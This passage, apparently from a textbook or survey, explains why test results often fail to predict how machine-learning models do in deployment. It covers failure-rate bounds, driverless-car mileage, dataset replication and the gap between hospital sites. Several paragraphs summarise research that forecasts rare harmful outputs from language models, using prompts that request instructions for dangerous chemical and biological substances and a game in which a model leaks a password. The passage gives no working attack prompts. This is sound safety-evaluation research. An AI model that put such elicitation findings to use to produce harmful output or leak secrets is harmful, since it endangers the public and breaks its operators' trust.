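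In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a "no-free-lunch" theorem about a world in which past observations don't help predict new ones. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight types. Someone has tasted six types and wants to predict whether each of the other two is tasty. The pair has four possible answers. Any prediction gets both types right under one answer, one right under two, and neither right under the last, so its average error across the four is 50%, whatever method produced it.

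The theorem assumes that all four answers are equally likely, regardless of how the first six types tasted. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. A weaker result holds without this assumption. For any method that uses only data, there is a situation in which it performs badly and another method performs well. Success on unseen cases therefore depends on how well a method's built-in preferences fit the world. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) draws the same lesson. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter argue that a preference for simple patterns is enough for every problem that has some structure.

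None of this makes a random test set underestimate error on average. In the earlier example, about 300 of 10,000 random test images would be of kinds missing from the training set, and developers could count the model's errors on them. The theorem matters for cases that neither set represents. The data alone are compatible with any error rate from 0 to 100% on those cases, so a forecast needs an assumption about how new cases resemble old ones.

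### Equal test error, different behaviour

Training data may also fail to determine how a model handles new cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models with about the same test error. This is a problem when the models behave differently on other data.

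One of their examples is a standard epidemic model. Let $\beta$ be the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and $D$ the average number of days they stay infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only this difference. The pairs $\beta = 0.2, D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.6, D = 2$ both give growth of 0.1 per day and fit the early data equally well. With the first pair, the model predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second, about 1.5%.

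D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, a number that sets the starting values and the order of the data. On the standard ImageNet test, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard scores were a poor guide to which classifiers would do better on the pixelated images.

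Most of the 56-point drop was common to all 50 classifiers, so it came from the change in the images. Underspecification accounts for the differences between the classifiers, which varied with the type of change. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.3 points on brightened images and 0.2 points on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. But classifiers with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. On average, two classifiers gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with about 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes.

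The problem also appeared in a medical model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions that differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training. Their scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller number of images from that camera did not explain the difference. A later article, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), recommends that developers write down what they require of a model beyond accuracy and test each requirement separately. A hospital that expects to change cameras could then choose among the ten versions by testing them on images from the new camera.

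## How much testing a rare failure requires

A model can pass thousands of tests in a row and still fail occasionally over millions of uses. If the test cases resemble those met in use, passing them all limits how common failures can be, and more tests make that limit tighter.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that each trial fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in $n$ trials is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this chance exactly 5%, since any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time:

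$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser limit of 2.2%. It would take about 150,000 images without an error to show that a classifier fails on no more than one case in 50,000, the rate of the snow-covered road signs in the earlier example.

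Even a good model can easily fail at least once during testing. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. With one failure, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, so a claim that the rate is below 0.1% would need about 4,700 trials. If the developers fix the fault instead, they have a new model and, strictly speaking, must restart the count.

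Robotics researchers often run fewer than 50 trials, because each one takes time on a real machine. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, tested a robot that had learned from human demonstrations to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. The robot succeeded in 4 of 50 trials (8%) with another red object in view and in 38 of 50 (76%) without one. The 95% lower bounds on those success rates are 3.5% and 64.1%, so a user who needs a 60% success rate could rely on the robot only when no other red object is in view. Even if all 50 trials had succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been 5.8%.

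These bounds also require independent trials under constant conditions. Vincent and colleagues warn against running trials until enough succeed, and against testing as daylight fades. The bounds hold only for the environment where the trials took place. When the researchers changed the colours of objects or backgrounds in five simulated tasks, performance fell sharply on two and hardly changed on the other three, with no obvious reason for the difference.

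### Miles driven without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles ($3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$) without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the same rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

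Driverless fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reported more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In October, Alphabet's chief executive said the total had passed 300 million, according to the Chinese outlet 观点新媒体 (*Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026).

Although this distance exceeds 275 million miles, it does not meet Kalra and Paddock's test, which also requires that nobody died. Waymo's headline comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries, and provides better evidence about crashes that are more common than fatal ones. Over the 221 million miles to March 2026, Waymo calculated that its cars had 47 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 94%. That implies about 3 such crashes where 50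 were expected, a difference far too large to be explained by chance.

The total also combines different cities and versions of the software, which may have different failure rates. If version or city $i$ has a failure rate of $p_i$ over $n_i$ miles, the chance of a clean record is about $e^{-\sum n_i p_i}$. A clean record therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that $\sum n_i p_i$ is at most 3. This limits the average rate, weighted by the miles already driven. A city that supplied 2% of the miles could have a rate as high as 50 times that limit.

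Waymo has not come close to driving 275 million miles in any single city. By March 2026, it had driven 80.6 million in Phoenix, 67.1 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 5.4 million in Atlanta. Even if nobody had died, the upper limit for Phoenix would be 3.7 deaths per 100 million miles, more than three times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. For Atlanta, it would be 56. Waymo starts with no driverless miles in each new city. It served 15 US cities in October and listed another 15 as next, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*.

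Software updates cause the same problem. Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, the whole fleet would have to run one unchanged version for more than 16 months to reach 275 million miles. Miles driven on earlier versions still support the limit if no update made the cars more dangerous, but those miles can't be used to check that.

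### Ultrahigh reliability

Civil aviation rules aim to keep catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to about one per billion flight hours. Showing this with the zero-failure bound would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years of operation for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that building in backups doesn't remove the need for this much testing. Suppose two teams write separate versions of a program, and each version fails once in 100,000 hours, a rate that testing can establish. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In a 1986 experiment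 by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together more often than independence would predict. Even slight dependence could make joint failures far more common than once in 10 billion hours. To measure the dependence, engineers would have to observe joint failures, which takes as much testing as they had hoped to avoid.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose someone knows nothing about a system's failure rate $\lambda$, treats every value as equally plausible, and then sees it run for $t$ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another $s$ hours is

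$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(t+s)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda} = \frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After a year without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of another such year but only a 0.1% chance of running a thousand more years without one. Some systems may well fail less than once in a billion hours, but Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a feasible amount of testing can't justify that claim unless the assessor already had strong grounds for believing it.

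### Conservative Bayesian inference

Those grounds might come from a careful design process or a mathematical proof about part of the software. Bayesian inference can combine them with test results, but it normally requires a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. Few engineers could defend the details of one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, presents a version that requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs. The calculation then uses the prior that gives the least favourable conclusion among those that fit these beliefs.

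For example, let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $p$ be a higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After $n$ clean trials, the least favourable prior has two points. It puts probability $\theta$ at exactly $\varepsilon$, the value in the favourable range that makes a clean record least likely. It puts the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $p$, the value in the unacceptable range that makes a clean record most likely. Bayes' rule then gives

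$$\Pr(\text{rate} \le p \mid n \text{ clean trials}) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

In this example, $p$ is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of that. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the cars are at least ten times safer than human drivers needs 76 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. An assessor who is 50% sure beforehand needs 300 million such miles, more than Kalra and Paddock calculated, and one who is 10% sure needs 524 million.

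Almost all of the reduction in testing comes from the prior belief. The first assessor began 90% sure that the cars were no worse than people, and 76 million miles raised this to 95%. For a target of one failure per billion hours, even a 90% prior belief that the system can never fail would shorten the test only from 340,000 years to about 85,000.

A single death would remove the guarantee, because the least favourable prior could then put the favourable 90% of its probability at a rate of exactly zero, which the death rules out. Zhao, Salako and colleagues, in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), avoid this by assuming a minimum rate that the cars could achieve, an assumption the assessor must also defend.

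### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures ignores how close the other trials came to failing. A prompt that gets a harmless answer from a language model once may still have a 1% chance of getting a harmful one on the next run. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the elicitation probability. Their method uses the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest value in a much larger deployment:

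1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test prompt, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to a particular answer.
2. Convert each one to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, use its rank to estimate $S$, the share of all prompts that would score higher, and fit the line $\ln S = a\psi + b$. The slope $a$ is negative.
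4. Extend the line. The score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds is $-(\ln n + b)/a$, which converts back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the share of cases above a high level falls roughly exponentially as the level rises.

Suppose one prompt in 100 scores above −2.0, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 0.06%, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5, which corresponds to 1.1%. The threshold rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. On this line, one prompt in 100,000 would score above −0.5 and so elicit the behaviour at least 19% of the time.

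Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72% of cases, but some missed by much more, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 in deployment, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

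Other quantities were easier to forecast. Forecasts of the share of prompts that would elicit the behaviour more than a set fraction of the time were off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell curve. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful output in the whole deployment were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude with 1,000 test prompts. That chance could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce a harmful output, because many small probabilities add up.

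These tests drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source, but real attackers change their prompts when earlier ones fail. The largest simulated deployments were also small compared with the billions of queries popular models receive.

### When the tail is heavier than the line

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out how such forecasts go wrong. Let $q(y)$ be the score that one input in $e^y$ exceeds. With $M$ test inputs and $N$ in deployment, the forecast has to get from $y = \ln M$ to $y + r$, where $r = \ln(N/M)$. If $q$ is smooth,

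$$q(y+r) \approx q(y) + q'(y)\,r + \tfrac{1}{2}q''(y)\,r^2.$$

A straight line captures only the first two terms. If the tail is heavier than exponential, meaning that extreme scores are more common than the line implies, $q''$ is positive and the forecast is too low. The shortfall grows roughly with the square of $r$. In the example above, suppose the next two tenfold increases add 0.6 and 0.7 to the score instead of 0.5 each. The worst prompt in 100,000 then succeeds about 30% of the time, not 19%. If the tail is lighter than exponential, the forecast is too high.

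The forecast is subject to chance error even when the tail is exactly exponential. With ten points and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, it tends to be too high. On average, it matches the worst case for a deployment 4.6 times larger.

A rare kind of input can cause a much worse underestimate. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs are of a dangerous kind, the chance that a test of $M$ inputs misses that kind and a deployment of $N$ inputs includes it is about $e^{-M\epsilon}(1-e^{-N\epsilon})$. For a kind that makes up one prompt in a hundred million, a test of a million prompts and a deployment of ten billion, the chance is about 99%. The scores of common prompts may contain no evidence of the rare kind, in which case fitting the line better would not help. Schwarzer and Niekum used real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with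 an offensive word. Their forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested.

One remedy is to train the model so that its worst deployment scores are easier to forecast. Training repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, forecasts the worst deployment scores from the test set, and adjusts the model to reduce the forecast error. But this could also make a model predictable by making it uniformly dangerous. In one trial run on a game where a language model must keep a password secret, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore uses the training signal from an input only when following it would lower that input's risk.

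In the password game, this training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, while training the model to leak less reduced it by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts after training concerned risks too small to matter. A version of the method that changes the model as little as possible is a more useful test, and it reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the main method reduced the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for better performance.

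Schwarzer and Niekum trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. The method also needs scores for deployment-sized sets of inputs during training, so it saves testing mainly when developers must make forecasts for many new sets of similar tasks. The guarantee is weaker still when deployment inputs come from a different distribution. They proved that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, once the deployment is large enough.

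## Accuracy on newly collected test sets

Researchers can measure how much test scores depend on the details of data collection by building a second test set in a slightly different way and scoring existing models on it.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In 2019, Recht and colleagues rebuilt two widely used image test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew new images from the same larger collection and matched the mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team labelled the images, as paid students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded around the same time as the originals. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to select those that showed the named object. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000 images and the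 new ImageNet set had 10,000.

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model dropped from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model from 82.9% to 72.2%. These drops are too large to be due to sampling error, which is at most about 1 point either way with 10,000 images.

Each extra point of accuracy on the original test set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is evidence against blaming the lower scores on reuse of the old test sets, which researchers had been tuning models on for almost ten years. If reuse were the cause, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Their results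 don't exclude the possibility that reuse had inflated every model's old score by the same amount.

Language tests show a similar pattern. In *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Miller (2022) describes a rebuilt version of SQuAD, a popular set of questions about Wikipedia articles. Miller reports no evidence of overfitting to the original test set after more than five years of reuse, but scores fell substantially on questions about other kinds of text.

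### Why the new images were harder

The difficulty of an image test depends on how strictly its builders filter the pictures. Recht and colleagues recorded each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of the named object. They then built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool and checked the labels in each. Models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original set when the average selection frequency was 0.93, 3.2 points lower when it was 0.85, and 11.8 points lower when it was 0.73. The main results use the last version because its selection frequency was closest to the original set's 0.71.

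Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this matching had failed. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so its measured frequency depended partly on chance. They compared this to flipping each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but will land heads only half the time in later flips. Similarly, a Flickr picture with a high measured frequency was more likely to owe it to chance than an ImageNet picture with the same frequency, because the ImageNet pictures had already passed a filter.

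A simple model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the true frequencies follow a Beta$(\alpha, \beta)$ distribution in the Flickr pool and a Beta$(\alpha+1, \beta)$ distribution, which has higher values, in ImageNet. Matching on the votes of $n$ workers then gives a mixture in which a share

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

follows the ImageNet distribution and the rest follows the unfiltered pool. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, 29% of the "matched" pictures would be no better than the pool.

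Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Both teams attribute most of the drop to harder images, but Engstrom and colleagues trace the difficulty to a statistical error in building the new test set.

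The correction also weakens the argument against reuse as the cause of the drop. After the correction, each point gained on the original ImageNet test set corresponded to a gain of 1.01 points on the new one, plus or minus 0.09, so it is no longer clear that later models gained more on the new images. Nor is there clear evidence of the smaller gains that heavy overfitting would predict. Some of the remaining 3.6-point drop could still come from reuse.

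### Larger changes between training and testing

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with changes that occur in real applications, whereas Recht and colleagues tried to change as little as possible in their new test sets. The table compares ordinary models' scores with and without these changes. Scores are percentages, except for the poverty task, which uses a correlation.

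| Task | What differs | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying animals in automatic photos | Camera location | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Identifying genetic changes in cell images | Experimental batch | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Predicting the activity of molecules | Molecular structure | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| Finding wheat heads in photos | Place and time | 63.3 | 49.6 |
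| Detecting toxic comments | Demographic group mentioned | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Classifying land use from satellites | Year and region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Estimating wealth from satellites | Country, urban or rural | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Judging the sentiment of product reviews | Reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Completing computer code | Software project | 75.4 | 67.9 |

These figures show how large drops can be but not how large they usually are, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with big drops and left out others where real shifts made little difference, such as recognising objects in driving footage from different places. The rows also use different measures. For toxic comments and product reviews, the table compares average accuracy with accuracy for a group or reviewer on which the model does poorly. Some of that difference would exist without any shift, because accuracy is always below average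 for some groups.

A lower score in a new place can also mean that the task is harder there. Wheat heads are harder to detect in dense fields, so even a model trained on such fields might do worse on them. To separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of training on other regions, Koh and colleagues trained a second wheat model partly on images from the test regions and scored both models there. The 13.7-point difference between the models is therefore the loss that suitable training data could recover. The deployment gap includes both this loss and any difference in difficulty.

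Koh and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy with three training methods that use information about where each training example came from, but these generally did no better than ordinary training. The exception was toxic comment detection, where giving more weight to groups with high error raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 56% to 70%.

### Accuracy on the line

Even large drops can be predictable. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that a model's accuracy on one test set often determines its accuracy on another almost exactly. The method has four steps:

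1. Score many models on a test set from P and on a labelled test set from Q.
2. Convert each accuracy $a$ to $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution. This "probit" scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%.
3. Fit a straight line through the points.
4. For a new model, find its accuracy on P, read off the matching value for Q, and convert it back to a percentage.

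Across 219 ImageNet models, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in converted accuracy on the rebuilt test set. For 162 satellite-image models from WILDS, it explained 98.4%. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data from P usually moved it along the line.

The scores that Recht and colleagues published are enough to try this. AlexNet, an early neural network, scored 56.5% on the original ImageNet test set and 44.0% on the new one. A later network, ResNet-152, scored 78.3% and 67.0%. On the probit scale, these points are (0.164, −0.151) and (0.782, 0.440), and the line through them has a slope of 0.955. PNASNet, the top model, scored 82.9% on the original, which converts to 0.950. Its predicted value on the new set is

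$$0.440 + 0.955 \times (0.950 - 0.782) = 0.600,$$

or 72.6%. The measured accuracy was 72.2%, with an interval from 71.3% to 73.1%.

A line fitted to the raw percentages would have been about as accurate here, predicting 71.9%. The probit scale helps more when the line is extended further. An older method scored 35.1% on the original test and 24.1% on the new one, for which the probit line predicts 25.1% and the raw line 21.4%.

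If the probit line continued upwards, a model with 90% accuracy on the original test would score about 82% on the new one. That drop of 8 points is smaller than AlexNet's 12.5 points, but the model's error would almost double, from 10% to 18%, whereas AlexNet's error rose by less than a third.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose the difficulty of the images in a test set is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and a model with skill $s$ classifies an image of difficulty $\tau$ correctly with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$. Its accuracy is then

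$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

On the probit scale, accuracy on each test set is a linear function of a model's skill, so accuracy on one set is also a linear function of accuracy on the other. Recht and colleagues don't claim this is the true explanation. It assumes that the same images are hard for every model and that one kind of skill matters on both test sets.

The prediction is an estimate, not a bound, because the next model may not fall on the line. Fitting the line also requires testing some models on labelled cases from Q, although later methods try to use agreement between models instead of labels. Developers who still have those labelled cases can test the new model on them, so the line is most useful to people who have only the published scores.

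### When better test scores mean worse performance

Under some shifts, a model's accuracy on the original test data is a poor predictor of its accuracy on the new data. Miller and colleagues found only a weak linear fit between the two when they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images. On the WILDS tumour task, models with 95% accuracy on slides from the hospitals used in training scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on slides from a new hospital.

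Models with higher test accuracy can even be less accurate in use. Suppose that in the training and test images, one animal nearly always appears on grass and another on sand, so the background identifies the animal correctly 95% of the time. In use, the background is right only half the time. The animal's shape is right 90% of the time in both settings. A model that relies on the background for a share $w$ of images and on shape for the rest has an accuracy of $0.90 + 0.05w$ on the test set and $0.90 - 0.40w$ in use. Each percentage point gained on the test set comes with a loss of 8 points in use, so a developer who picks the model with the best test score will pick the one that is least accurate in use.

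Teney, Oh and colleagues found this pattern on the tumour task in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022). They retrained the last layer of each of ten trained networks for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all cases, accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy at the familiar hospitals rose. They found similar trade-offs, of varying strength, in four of five other datasets.

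Earlier studies may have missed the trade-off because of the models they compared. When Teney and colleagues kept only models trained for ten passes through the training data and plotted all the networks together, the trade-off was no longer visible. They can't say how common such trade-offs are, but their results show that developers shouldn't assume a positive relationship.

The line can also slope upward for a whole test set even when it slopes downward for part of it. Suppose a better model gains 20 points on 23% of the images and loses 3 points on the other 77%. Its overall accuracy rises by 2.3 points.

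Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset, used some of them to find images on which models with higher test accuracy did worse, and checked the result on the remaining models. In one experiment, they trained models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections and evaluated them on a fifth. Test accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on all 71,433 new images, but −0.60 with accuracy on a subset of 55,000.

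Selecting images for a negative correlation makes one easier to find, but the difficulty of the images alone doesn't explain the result, because the correlation was close to zero on the images that models most often got wrong. The subsets varied widely in size, and the largest with a clearly negative correlation made up only 6% of a dataset of sketches. A hospital would have trouble recognising the affected patients in advance. For example, conditions of the lining of the lungs were only somewhat more common in the X-ray subset (68%) than in the full set (61%).

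### Does broader training data close the gap?

Many developers now start from a model pretrained on a large, varied dataset. Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned for a specific task did better on both the old and new test sets. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 sets and the satellite images, these models stayed on the same line as models without pretraining, but on the wildlife photos they followed a different line. One possible reason is that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with new camera positions but not with satellite images, all taken from directly above.

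Models trained only on ImageNet also did worse on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, but their accuracy dropped less than that of models trained on CIFAR-10. This suggests that the usual drop comes partly from training on images like those in the original test set and partly from the new images being harder.

It is less clear which data count as new for more recent vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. Salaudeen and colleagues tested some of these models without training them on the tasks. The correlations stayed positive, between 0.62 and 1.00, even on the subsets chosen to reverse the relationship. The researchers warn against interpreting this as robustness, because the models may have trained on neither the original nor the new data or, since many of the datasets are public, on both.

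Training on test items can also make a model look more robust than it is. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained vision-language models on popular benchmarks and found that the models failed on altered versions of the items. Outsiders often can't check for such contamination because companies keep much of their training data secret.

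Broader training data can close the gap for the conditions it covers well, but a gap can remain for others. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) warns that vision-language models that do well on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts or screenshots. Teney and colleagues add that more data from the same biased sources may only turn missing situations into rare ones, which can be just as hard for a model. A company that wants to use a model on its own scanned invoices should therefore test it on recent, unpublished invoices, even if it scores well on public photographs.

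## Performance at new sites

A company usually tests a diagnostic model at a few hospitals, then sells it mostly to others. A test on new patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data is called internal validation, and a test at other hospitals is called external validation. Medical researchers have published many comparisons of the two.

Most of these studies report the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Unlike an error rate, the AUC doesn't depend on how common the disease is or on the score at which the model raises an alarm, so two hospitals with the same AUC can have different deployment errors.

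### What differs between sites

One difference between sites is their equipment. A model that checks metal parts may have learned what scratches look like under one factory's lamps, and a model that counts cars may fail in a city where the cameras hang lower. Hospitals use different scanners and settings.

The mix of cases also varies between sites. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that looks for broken bones in neck scans. At a new site with older patients, its sensitivity, the share of fractures it found, hardly changed (85% to 86%), but its specificity, the share of uninjured patients it correctly cleared, fell from 94% to 70%. Changes in the spine with age may explain this drop, although the study compared only 50 patients with fractures and 50 without.

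Staff also keep records differently. If one hospital orders a blood count for everyone on arrival and another only for patients who look ill, a missing blood count means something different at each.

### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

A model can also learn to identify the site itself. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays to train and test neural networks. The images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained at NIH had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. One trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH.

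The network trained on both hospitals together had an AUC of only 0.805 on new Mount Sinai patients, 0.733 on new NIH patients and 0.815 in Indiana. Its performance looked much better when the new patients from Mount Sinai and NIH were pooled, with an AUC of 0.931.

The high combined score came largely from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of NIH's. Consider a rule that gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low score. Let $a$ be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and $b$ the share of other images that come from NIH. Counting ties as half, the rule has an AUC of

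$$ab + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[a(1-b) + (1-a)b\right] = \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

In the full data, $a$ is 91% and $b$ is 80%, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on the test images, although it ignores the patients' lungs.

Neural networks can easily learn such a rule. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of test images from NIH and Mount Sinai. It relied partly on the labels that mark the left and right sides of the image.

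To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers assembled groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital, with an overall rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the two hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the AUC rose on new patients from the two hospitals but not in Indiana.

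The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Differences in labelling may also explain some of the drops between hospitals. One program labelled the NIH images from doctors' reports, a different program labelled the Mount Sinai images the same way, and people labelled the Indiana images.

### How much performance drops

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms with both internal and external results, and 81% did worse externally. On a performance scale from 0 to 1, 49% lost at least 0.05 and 24% lost at least 0.10. The size of the drop was not related to any of the study characteristics the reviewers examined. Suleman and colleagues found a median drop in AUC of only about 0.03, but their review covers six studies.

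Researchers with data from several hospitals can train a model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* (2026) did this for a model of medication discrepancies in 328 dialysis patients at four centres. The AUC was 0.723 on the training data and 0.701 after a standard correction for overfitting. When the researchers left out one centre at a time, the AUC fell to 0.601, with values at individual centres ranging from 0.462 to 0.789. The standard correction resamples patients from the same four centres, so it can't measure how well the model performs at a new one. With only 70 to 100 patients per centre, some of the spread between centres is due to chance.

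Other models lose much less. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* (2026) reports that the score of a model of deaths among 1,782 patients at four hospitals fell from 0.769 on the training data to 0.753 at hospitals left out of training.

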